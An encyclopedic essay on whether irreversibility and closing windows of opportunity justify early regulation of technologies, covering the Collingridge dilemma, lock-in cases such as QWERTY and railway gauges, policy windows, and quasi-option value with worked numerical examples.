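# Irreversibility and windows of opportunity as arguments for early regulation of emerging technologies

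## What does it mean to regulate a technology before it is too late?

Early regulation means making binding rules for a technology before anyone understands its effects well. Governments usually wait until a product has injured people or polluted a river, work out the cause, and then write a rule. Advocates of early regulation usually argue either that some harms are permanent or that a government that waits will lose its ability to act. Versions of both arguments appear in disputes over nuclear power, genetic engineering, the climate and artificial intelligence (AI). In *From Ethics to Law*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2023) treats the real question about emerging technologies as when to regulate them, rather than whether to.

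### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard statement of this timing problem comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects: people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to avoid them. Collingridge thought that one or both conditions usually fail. Early in a technology's development, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences", and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

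The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to control early on, when its harms are unknown, but hard to control by the time they are known. It combines an information problem with a power problem. The information problem is that nobody can predict a technology's effects well until people have built it and used it widely. The power problem is that wide use makes the technology hard to change, because other technologies come to depend on it and firms and users acquire an interest in keeping it as it is.

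Collingridge's own example was the motor car. He argued that in 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or dependence on a fuel that will run out. By the time these effects were obvious, decades later, they had become very difficult to change.

The parliamentary record supports his point about information. When the House of Lords debated motor cars on 29 July 1908, Lord Willoughby, who opened, complained above all about dust (Hansard, 1908). He cited a market gardener at Brentford whose produce it had ruined, and he had counted 932 accidents and 215 deaths in the newspapers of 1907. A Royal Commission two years earlier had also ranked dust first among the risks of motor cars, as Chesterman notes. A minister who legislated that summer on the best evidence available would have regulated dust and speed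 but not exhaust emissions, though transport now produces about a quarter of all energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

The example fits less well on power. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, a keen motorist, roughly estimated that Britain had only about 60,000 cars and 40,000 motor cycles in 1908. Yet Willoughby already complained that motorists had "every possible social and financial influence behind them", and he conceded that the police could not enforce the limit of twenty miles an hour on the open road. Montagu warned that drastic legislation would hit many workers and a large amount of capital. So control was already becoming difficult in the year that Collingridge picked as the easy one, and knowledge of the worst harms was still decades away. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and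 "late" mean. The car suggests that this vagueness matters, because the period when control is easy can end well before the harms are well understood.

In other cases the two periods overlap, and the dilemma is much weaker. Croy objects that foresight comes in degrees. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could have forecast the car's in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes a similar point about pollution. A new machine may work in an unfamiliar way but emit familiar substances, whose path through air and water scientists already understand. The article credits the United States and other industrial democracies with remarkable success in limiting such risks over forty years, which would have been impossible if the dilemma applied fully in every case. Collingridge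 did not think the dilemma was hopeless either. He recommended preferring decisions whose mistakes people can find and correct cheaply.

Discussions of the dilemma often include the related pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The pacing problem is narrower than the dilemma. Passing laws faster would ease it, but even a fast parliament could not have legislated in 1908 against a harm it had not yet imagined.

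### Permanent harm and the passing chance

People who say that it will soon be "too late" may be making either of two claims, which they often conflate. One is that a change will be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it, or that undoing it would take more money or effort than anyone is likely to spend. Irreversibility comes in degrees. Felling a wood that can grow back in a century is less irreversible than driving a species extinct. The other claim is that a window of opportunity will close, after which it will be much harder or impossible for a government to adopt a rule or for the rule to work. If the window closes for good, there is a point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent a given outcome, whether or not anyone notices it at the time.

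The motor car of 1908 shows that irreversible harm and a lost chance to regulate can each occur without the other. The 215 deaths were irreversible, but Parliament could lower a speed limit or stiffen a penalty in any later year and save lives from then on. Dust was nearly the opposite case. It settles and washes off, and Montagu could already report excellent results from dustless paving in Hampshire villages. The Royal Commission had found that cars raised comparatively little dust below ten miles an hour, so holding them to the pace of a horse would have prevented most of it, but the chance to impose such a limit had gone. Even Willoughby, who was unsympathetic to motorists, called such a rule "ridiculous and impossible to enforce".

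Irreversibility and closing windows call for different responses. If a step is irreversible, there is reason to hesitate before taking it, and economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. A closing window is a reason to regulate quickly, even where people could repair the harm at some expense. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the case for strong intervention in a complex system may weaken over time, because an early measure based on poor information could prevent the harm while a later, better-informed one no longer works. On that view, a government that has missed the window should probably turn to something else, such as coping with the damage.

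International law explicitly addresses irreversibility but not windows of opportunity. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which Chesterman quotes as a leading statement of the precautionary principle, refers to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Where such threats exist, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Because this passage doesn't mention windows, anyone who cites it to support a deadline still has to show separately that there is one.

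### Rules on use, rules on release and development limits

"Regulating early" can also mean different interventions, depending on what the rule restricts. A rule on use, such as a speed limit, governs what people may do with a technology they already have. A rule on release sets conditions a maker must meet before distributing a product, as when a drug company must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. A rule on development limits how capable a technology may become or how fast it may advance, regardless of its intended use.

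For the car of 1908, a limit of ten miles an hour through villages would have been a rule on use. The Royal Commission also considered changing the car's structure to reduce dust, and Parliament could have turned that into a rule on release by banning the sale of any model that failed a dust test. A rule on development would have capped the power of every engine built, including those that never left the workshop. These kinds of rule can overlap. Willoughby observed that no one had yet invented a car that raised no dust at twenty miles an hour, so a strict enough dust test would have kept every fast car off the market and discouraged people from building them.

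A rule on use can be narrow, since legislators can wait to see which conduct does the damage. But officials must then police every user, which they could not do in 1908. A limit on development requires the authorities to watch only the developers, who are usually far fewer. However, they have to impose it when they know least about the harms, and it prevents good uses along with bad ones. Developers may also go elsewhere. Chesterman gives the example of stem cell research, where one of the main consequences of the limits the United States imposed in 2001 was that American researchers fell behind those abroad. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work by the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that he is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because the techniques either have both good and bad uses or do not correspond neatly to any identifiable harm.

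The argument for restricting development is that a rule on use works only if somebody is able to obey it. Chesterman, in *When to Regulate AI*, argues that keeping AI under human control requires limits on the kinds of system people may develop, to guard against systems that nobody can contain. He adds that if general AI threatened human existence, that could justify a ban on research comparable to the restrictions on biological and chemical weapons.

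### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for early regulation has five premises:

1. The technology could cause serious harm.
2. The harm, or whatever causes it, would be hard to reverse.
3. Control is easier now than it will be later.
4. The knowledge needed to settle the matter will not arrive in time.
5. The cost of acting now is tolerable.

Therefore governments should regulate now.

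Collingridge's dilemma supplies only the premises about control and knowledge, so it does not by itself favour early rules. His complaint about the early stage was that people know too little then to justify controlling anything. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments, and it is easy to leap from "control gets harder" to "act now". *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how well countries have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, concludes from the dilemma that now is the time to build governance infrastructure. The leap is fairly harmless there, because the proposal is for institutions that could respond if the need arose, and these impose little burden compared with a restriction. Deriving a development limit from the dilemma would require proving much more about the size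 of the harm and the burden of the limit.

The premise about harm is in some tension with the premise about knowledge, because believing that a technology could do serious damage requires knowing something about it. Croy points out that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer one path of development to another. So the argument has force only when the evidence makes the harm credible without showing how likely it is or which rule would best prevent it. Much of what people call precaution doesn't meet that condition. In Chesterman's example of self-driving cars, the exact failure rate may be uncertain, but everybody understands what a crash is, and regulators can weigh the danger against that of human drivers in the ordinary way.

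Control does not always get harder with time, either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a pattern that the regulation of well-understood pollutants has tended to follow. Manufacturers first put millions of dirty cars on the road, and campaigners for cleaner ones lost their first political fight or two. Then the growing number of cars made the damage harder to deny, engineers showed that controls were feasible at moderate cost, and stricter rules followed. For these pollutants the political fight got easier with time, the opposite of what the premise about control requires. However, the article adds that late control counts as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime.

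An invented case shows how the argument for early regulation depends on each of its premises. A company asks for a permit to stock a lake with fish genetically modified to grow fast. Biologists think the fish could starve out the native species, and once they had bred, nobody could remove them all. The government can easily refuse the permit today. A proper study would take five years, and refusal would cost the company a season's profit. Refusing seems right, but changing any one of these facts weakens the case for it. If the new fish would only thin out the native stock a little, there is little harm to prevent. If the company supplies sterile fish, the lake will recover once they die. If the fish must first spend several years in sealed tanks and need a second permit before release, the government can refuse just as easily then. If a short trial could answer the biologists' question by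 spring, it makes sense to wait for the result. And if the town beside the lake is going hungry, refusing the permit may do more harm than granting it.

The argument fails in each variation, though the government might still have another reason to refuse. Opponents of autonomous weapons, as Chesterman describes them, hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however the harms and benefits compare. Their view supports making a rule early, but it does not depend on irreversibility or a closing window of opportunity.

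AI has made the argument prominent because generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, spread faster than policy could follow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* notes that many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment. Companies also keep deploying AI in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that this makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. Some researchers also warn of future systems that nobody could control.

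## What makes a technology hard to reverse, and why do chances to act close?

The argument for early regulation assumes that a harm would be hard to reverse and that control is easier now than it will be later. Whether either is true of a particular technology depends on what would hold it in place. Some mechanisms only delay change until old machines wear out, while others are permanent.

### How an early lead takes over a market

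Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because makers learn to build them better and users benefit from having what everyone else has. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) uses a simple model of it to show how small accidents can lead to lock-in, where a technology stays in use because switching has become costly, even if a better choice exists.

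In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose on arrival and cannot switch later. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. In the version in Puffert's *Path Dependence*, a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 to them at the start and the other is worth 8. Each adoption of a technology then adds 0.1 to its value for everyone.

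At first, buyers follow their own taste. Suppose that by chance A has 20 adopters and B has 10. Someone who prefers B now values A at 10 and B at 11, and still chooses B. But if A has 36 adopters and B has 15, that person values A at 11.6 and B at only 11.5. Even people who prefer B now choose A, and each purchase widens the gap.

| A's lead over B, in adopters | How much better B is for a buyer who prefers it | Chance that A takes all later sales |
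|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 74% |
| 20 | 0 | 98% |
| 21 | −0.1 | 100% |
| 121 | −10.1 | 100% |

The lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. The chances in the table follow from the standard formula for that game, assuming that an indifferent buyer sticks to personal taste. A mathematical restatement, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, describes the threshold as a point of no return. One of the technologies is certain to cross it eventually, after an average of 441 buyers with these numbers.

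The table also shows that intervening becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When sales are level, persuading ten extra people to buy A raises its chance of winning from one in two to about three in four. When A's lead has just reached 21, a subsidy slightly above 0.1 would persuade the next buyer who prefers B to choose it. A hundred buyers later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1, which is more than B was originally worth to such a buyer.

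Using an earlier version of the model, Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that timing is all-important under increasing returns but matters little under diminishing returns, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once builders have used the best dam sites. He advised a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. But he conceded that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to determine, so Collingridge's information problem recurs just when intervention is easiest. The result also depends on returns continuing to rise. If the benefits of experience run out and returns to both technologies level off, both can survive.

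### What else holds a technology in place

Sunk investment is the simplest mechanism. Suppose an old furnace costs 40 a year to run, while a better one would cost 30 a year to run plus 20 a year to pay for. The owner will sensibly keep the old furnace, because the money spent building it is gone either way. Puffert calls this the most trivial kind of persistence, since it lasts only as long as the equipment. A regulator can often deal with it by applying a new rule only to new furnaces.

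Dependence between the parts of a system can last much longer. The standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked with it there and kept it for his railways. None of the original equipment is still running, but new trains and track have to fit what is already in use. Many railway engineers would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, though they don't think the gains would justify the cost of conversion. People and institutions also become part of such systems when colleges teach the established method and professionals build careers on it.

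The people who benefit from a technology may also acquire the power to defend it. British railways kept hauling tiny coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Scott that modern wagons, owned by the railways, would have saved about 56 percent of operating costs. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. The collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged the railways to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. Parliament had good reason to protect wagon owners in the mid-nineteenth century, when railways might have exploited them, but by the twentieth century this regulation was helping to keep an obsolete technology in use.

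Knowledge persists even if nobody uses it, so a government can close a factory but cannot make chemists forget a process they have read about. It may still be able to control other things the process requires, such as a rare material or years of practice. Publication is therefore hardest to reverse when readers need little beyond the published information. This is one reason people disagree about open weights, the practice of publishing an AI model's learned parameters so that anyone can copy and run the model.

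Physical damage differs from all of these because it can outlast the technology that caused it. The problem of QWERTY would end if everyone switched keyboards, but an extinct species stays extinct even if people abandon the technology that wiped it out. Some technologies, such as pesticides, combine physical damage with lock-in. Farmers can use predatory insects against pests, but pesticide drifting in from neighbouring fields often makes this impossible, so a farmer who wants to give up pesticides may need the neighbours to give them up too. Fossil fuels combine the two on a far larger scale, because their emissions last for centuries and whole economies depend on them. This dependence is known as carbon lock-in.

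### The QWERTY dispute

Lock-in would be much less of a worry if markets nearly always settled on the best technology. The best-known test case is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop the typebars, the metal arms that print the letters, from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over his machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and the home row of their "Ideal" keyboard, where a typist's fingers rest, held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

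In David's account, the deciding factor was touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. Typists learned the keyboard they expected offices to have, and offices bought the keyboard typists knew. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already used. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was becoming the standard, just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it. David thought the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak keyboard gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

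*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. It showed that the more dramatic claims rested on dubious experiments, and it cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at between two and six percent. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, later estimated about ten percent. Puffert accepts that switching would not be worthwhile, but he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim that typing instruction gave QWERTY its lead. He concludes that history did matter, though it left people with a keyboard that is only somewhat inferior.

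Later work has also undermined the idea that the design was an accident. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often two letters on neighbouring typebars appear next to each other in *A Tale of Two Cities*, since those are the pairs that jam. On an 1896 Remington, such a pair would come up about once in 860 words with a QWERTY layout, once in 27 with Dvorak, and once in 14 with an alphabetical layout. So QWERTY was an excellent solution to the mechanical problem of its day, though that doesn't make it the best layout for a computer, which has no typebars. If anything, Kay's result fits the pattern that Arthur thought most common in practice, where people adopt a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and the technology stays.

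The dispute is partly about what counts as a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the influence of past choices on present ones. In the first degree, the past matters but does no harm. In the second, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. Only the third degree is a market failure, because people knew of a better, feasible alternative and still did not choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt this happens often, because anyone who sees the better alternative can make money from it.

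They illustrate the point with another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at first and B only 4, but A gains 0.1 with each adoption and B gains 0.3. Buyers who look only at today's value all choose A. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31. But an owner of B who knew these figures could sell it below cost to the early buyers and raise the price later.

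Other cases provide mixed evidence of lock-in to worse technology. VHS video recorders beat the supposedly superior Betamax machines, but they had longer playing times, which mattered more to most buyers. The coal wagons are a stronger example. Puffert thinks they may be a third-degree case, though nobody has calculated whether the savings would have covered the cost of changing the law and the ownership of the wagons. The economist Cowan argued that the light-water nuclear reactor, adapted from submarines and rushed into use during the Cold War, may have beaten designs that could have been better. This is hard to check because nobody developed the alternatives as far.

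So lock-in seems to be common, but few cases of large, avoidable losses have been proven. That is a good reason to distrust officials who want to pick the best keyboard, but a weaker objection to early safety rules, because the owner of a safer technology may be unable to profit from preventing harm to outsiders. Exhaust fumes, unlike a slow keyboard, mostly harm people who didn't buy the product. Liebowitz and Margolis also set aside regrets that nobody could have foreseen, which are the ones that worried Collingridge. Their argument still has some force against regulating early to prevent such regrets, since a ministry in 1908 could not have foreseen them either.

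### What "irreversible" means

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that nearly every choice is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only forward. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project for five years, the oil remains, but nobody can go back and use it in the years when it would otherwise have been available. Permanence alone is therefore a poor reason for precaution, since even a minor loss, such as that of a wisdom tooth, can be permanent.

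Sunstein, a legal scholar, distinguishes two useful meanings of irreversibility. Economists usually mean the loss of options. Someone who makes an investment that cannot be recovered gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed the decision. Environmentalists often mean the loss of something irreplaceable. If tigers die out, neither money nor another animal can make up for them. People still make trade-offs about such things, and a species can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable. Sunstein thinks that the first meaning fits climate change best and that the second fits extinction.

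The genetically modified fish described earlier show why the difference matters. If the government refuses the permit to keep its options open, its case depends on learning something useful from the five-year study. That case would fail if no study could settle the question, but the government could still refuse on the ground that the native fish are irreplaceable. However, their irreplaceability gives little guidance on how much the government should give up to save them.

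Regulation can also cause both kinds of loss. Sunstein notes that money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and that a country that switches from coal to nuclear power takes on other irreversible risks. He concludes that people usually face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on each side.

A decision can also become hard to reverse without any change in the law. Sunstein discusses a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on the US law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer reasoned that administrators are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun. Even if an agency can still legally cancel a road, a study that arrives when the road is almost complete probably won't change the agency's decision.

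### Political windows and technical windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of when governments act, based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He thought of problems, policies and politics as separate streams. Officials notice problems through statistics, complaints or disasters. Specialists work on policies, often for years before anyone in power is interested. Politics changes independently of both, through events such as an election or a shift in the public mood.

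A window opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates the chance to bring all three together. It rarely stays open long. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, or they may fail and turn to something else. News coverage fades, sympathetic officials leave, and sometimes nobody has a workable proposal ready. In 1908, for instance, everyone could see the dust, but Lord Willoughby had no speed limit to propose that the police could enforce.

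Besides this political window for adopting a rule, there is a technical window, the period in which the rule would work. Its length depends on mechanisms such as lock-in and the spread of knowledge, and it need not coincide with the political window. Before a technology has hurt anybody, it may be easy to control, but legislators see no problem. A disaster makes them willing to act, but by then the technology may already be in wide use.

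At Love Canal, New York, for example, a chemical company buried thousands of tons of waste in the 1940s and early 1950s, when a rule could have kept it out of the ground. The site became a national scandal only in 1978, after chemicals had seeped into homes, and Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980. The law provided money to clean up old dumps and made polluters liable, but it came decades too late to prevent the burial.

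Disasters sometimes prompt regulation while it can still work. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver and tightened the rules for approving drugs. The rules worked well for later drugs because each one needed its own approval, which the regulator could refuse. The gap between the two windows is most dangerous when a single release is enough to do lasting damage, as with the fish in the lake. Kefauver's bill also suggests that advocates who lack political support can prepare a workable rule in advance, so that they don't have to invent one in the few months when legislators are listening.

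### How to tell whether a window is closing

Anyone who wants a rule has a motive to say that time is short, because legislators tend to put off whatever can wait. Such warnings are also hard to check afterwards, because nobody finds out whether a government that acted could safely have waited, and when a government waits and things go badly, an earlier rule might have failed too.

People who warn that it will soon be too late to act often don't say which action they mean. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that people worried about AI should care most about the day they lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. That could come years before any AI system holds political power, for instance if AI became so profitable that political opposition made it impossible to slow down. A commenter replied that the point of no return depends on which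 interventions are being considered, just as the last moment to catch a falling ball in a net depends on how strong the net is. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had meant the influence of a particular group of people. The commenter also doubted that there would usually be one identifiable moment rather than a gradual loss of influence, a possibility Kokotajlo had himself raised.

A credible warning should therefore specify which measure will stop working and what will make it fail. In the model with buyers who prefer A or B, an observer who knew the payoffs could tell from sales figures alone that the threshold was approaching. Real observers don't know the payoffs, but they can check whether the cost of conversion and the number of other systems that depend on the technology are rising. If both are flat, the window is probably not closing for those reasons. If they are rising fast, there is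 a case for hurrying even though nobody can predict exactly when the window will close.

Windows that seem to have closed can also reopen. North America had six widely used railway gauges by the 1870s. That must have looked hard to undo, but the railways soon agreed on one gauge when long-distance traffic made it worthwhile. Spain, however, has kept its own gauge, and Puffert cites an estimate of 5 billion dollars for converting it. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked Britain's "silly little bobtailed" coal wagons. They stayed in use for about thirty more years and were replaced only after the government nationalised the railways and the collieries. A change of government or ownership can reopen a window that vested interests have closed, but it cannot bring back an extinct species or make people forget a published method.

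## Why can it be rational to hold back before the harm is known?

The chance that a government will soon know more is a better reason for caution than permanence alone, which is a weak one. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year showed that this chance can justify postponing an irreversible step even if the step would be beneficial on average.

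In Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities must choose between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. They can fell the trees this year or later, but they cannot restore the forest, and they do not yet know how much it is worth. Analysts usually replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and chose the option with the higher total, as Fisher (1997) admits he did himself in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. This method ignores the fact that once the trees are felled, anything learned later about the forest's value comes too late to use. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". The size of that adjustment is the quasi-option value, which is the extra value of delaying an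 irreversible choice so that later information can inform it.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. Each period, it yields 10 if it is harmless and loses 30 if it is harmful. The government considers two periods and gives them equal weight.

On average, a period with the technology is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so adopting it now, with no way back, is worth 4 over both periods. If the government waits and learns nothing, it will still adopt in the second period, because the average is still positive. It then gets only 2, having missed the first period's benefits.

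Now suppose a study will show by the start of the second period whether the technology is harmful. A government that waits will adopt the technology if it is harmless and reject it otherwise. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, twice as much as adopting now.

The study raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8 without making the technology any safer. It lets the government avoid a loss of 30 in the one case out of five where the loss would occur. The gain of 6, a fifth of 30, is the quasi-option value.

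Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a general derivation. Write X for the second-period payoff from having the technology, and count the payoff from not having it as zero. A government that has waited and learned X gets the larger of X and zero in each case, which is worth E[max(X, 0)] on average. One that has waited without learning must make the same choice in every case, and gets max(E[X], 0). The quasi-option value is the difference:

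E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

This value can never be negative, because choosing the better option case by case cannot do worse on average than making one choice for all cases (an instance of Jensen's inequality). It is zero if no possible finding would change the decision.

This derivation does not assume a dislike of risk. The figures 2, 4 and 8 are plain averages, so even a government indifferent between a certain 10 and a coin toss for 20 or nothing would prefer to wait for the study. Fisher explains that Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their idea from an older kind of option value, which depends on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

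The reasoning also applies beyond forests and other environmental questions. Fisher shows that the formula is equivalent to one the economists Dixit and Pindyck use for business investment. A firm is deciding whether to build a factory whose cost it can't recover, and the price of the product may rise or fall next year. If the firm waits, it gives up a year of sales but avoids building a factory it would regret if the price falls.

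How likely must the harm be before waiting is the better choice? With the payoffs above, the answer is about one in seven.

| Chance of harm | Adopt now, irreversibly | Wait for the study, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 12 | 9 |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 25% | 0 | 7.5 |
| 30% | −4 | 7 |

If the chance of harm is below one in seven, the government should go ahead, because waiting would forgo more in benefits than it would avoid in losses. Above one in four, the technology does more harm than good on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would already reject it. The quasi-option value changes the immediate decision only between those two figures, where the technology looks worthwhile on average but waiting is better.

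Advocates of early bans can overlook that the argument for holding back supports a temporary halt while somebody does the research, rather than a permanent ban. In the bottom row, where the chance of harm is 30 percent, a permanent ban is worth zero and waiting for the study is worth 7, because the technology will probably turn out to be harmless. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise argues that waiting is always better than committing to preserve a forest for ever, so long as some possible finding would favour developing it.

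### Three conditions

Sunstein quotes Fisher's later list of three conditions for an option to wait to have value: future costs and benefits are uncertain, that uncertainty may shrink over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. The example shows what happens when each condition is missing.

If the government already knows whether the technology is harmful, a study would add nothing. The government should adopt the technology if it is harmless and reject it otherwise.

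The case for waiting depends on the prospect of learning more than people who appeal to irreversibility often acknowledge. If the study has only a probability r of producing an answer in time, waiting is worth 2 + 6r, which exceeds the 4 from adopting now only if r is greater than one third. So a government that wants to delay on these grounds should be able to name the question it expects to answer and give some reason to think the answer will arrive. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the answer does not depend on development. They have in mind research into the medicinal properties of a wild species, which botanists can do without clearing its habitat. If the harm showed up only once people used the technology, the government would learn nothing by waiting.

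The example also shows how much irreversibility is needed to justify waiting. Suppose the government will learn by the second period whether the technology is harmful, even if it hasn't adopted it. If it has adopted the technology and regrets it, there is a probability q that it can't withdraw it. Adopting now is still worth 2 on average in the first period. In the second, the cases where the technology is harmless add 8 to the average, and the cases where it is harmful and can't be withdrawn subtract 6q. Adopting now is therefore worth 10 − 6q, compared with 8 for waiting.

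If withdrawal always works, q is zero and adopting now is worth 10, so it is better to try the technology and withdraw it if it proves harmful. If withdrawal never works, adopting now is worth only 4. Waiting is better only when q exceeds one third. The chance of learning has the same threshold, because in both cases waiting gives up 2 and might avoid a loss of 6. If the government could always withdraw the technology but had to pay to do so, waiting would be better only if withdrawal cost more than 10. In the earlier case of the genetically modified fish, a company that supplied sterile fish would bring q close to zero, and most of the economic case for waiting would disappear.

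### How much is the option worth?

Quasi-option value differs from the value of information, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example, a government without a study would adopt now and get 4, while one that expected a study would wait and get 8. The value of information is therefore 4, the most the government should pay for the study. But a government that had already decided to wait, perhaps because its parliament was in recess, would get only 2 without the study, so it would pay up to 6, which is the quasi-option value. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that the two are distinct but that the value of information sets a bound. Fisher and Hanemann specify that this is a lower bound on the quasi-option value.

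A positive quasi-option value does not by itself justify delay. It must exceed the benefit the government gives up by waiting. At a 10 percent chance of harm, waiting is worth 9 with the study and 6 without it, so the quasi-option value is 3. Adopting immediately brings in 6 in the first period alone, so the government should go ahead. It should also pay nothing for the study, because it would not wait for the result. The term itself can confuse readers because the OECD prefers to use it for the net gain from waiting, which in the main example is 4 rather than 6.

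Estimates for real cases are rare. Fisher and Hanemann analysed a partly hypothetical case involving a wild perennial relative of maize that grows in remote mountains in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. They assumed a one-in-four chance of any benefit from preserving the land. The expected future benefits were 0.76 billion dollars from preservation and 3.11 billion from development, so a simple comparison of future benefits would strongly favour development. The quasi-option value was 0.33 billion dollars, so immediate development would be worthwhile only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much. This threshold is significant, but not very high if development is lucrative.

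The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues that similarly found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but mattered considerably less than questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. A survey of 158 people about Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The chance to learn for another year before committing was worth more than three-quarters of what respondents would pay to improve the water. In this case, the option value was a reason to delay the environmental measure, because the costs of a measure can be irreversible too. The OECD thinks the evidence is too limited to say which of these findings is typical.

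### When better information does not call for more caution now

In the two-period example, the government either adopts the technology or does not, and the benefits of each period are added together. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher note that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for cases like this, where either the choice is all or nothing or benefits rise in proportion to use. Many decisions are about quantity, such as how much of a pesticide farmers may spray this year. For such decisions, economists have argued for decades about whether the prospect of better information should make people use less now.

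Larry Epstein gave the main general result in 1980, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates it. The result depends on how a little more use today would change the best outcome achievable later, and how that change varies with the probability that the technology is harmful. If the graph of the change against the probability is concave (bends downwards), a decision-maker who expects better information should use the technology less today, and if it is convex (bends upwards), they should use it more.

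Holding back can be rational because new information can move a government's beliefs about harm in either direction. In the two-period example, a government that learns nothing still sees a 20 percent chance of harm in the second period. It would adopt the technology then anyway, so it loses nothing in that period by having adopted early. With the study, its estimate of the chance of harm moves to either zero or 100 percent. Early adoption again loses nothing in the first case, but it loses 30 in the second. The average loss therefore rises from zero to 6. This is the concave case, and the 6 is again the quasi-option value.

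One of Epstein's examples is convex for some people and concave for others. A person divides her wealth between spending and saving over three periods, and before the second she will learn something about the return on her later savings. Saving more now keeps her options open. If she doesn't mind when she spends, the prospect of learning leads her to save more, so that she can take advantage of good news. But if she strongly prefers to spend about the same amount in every period, it leads her to save less and so give up some flexibility. The information will help her manage her money better later, and she evens out her spending by using some of that gain today.

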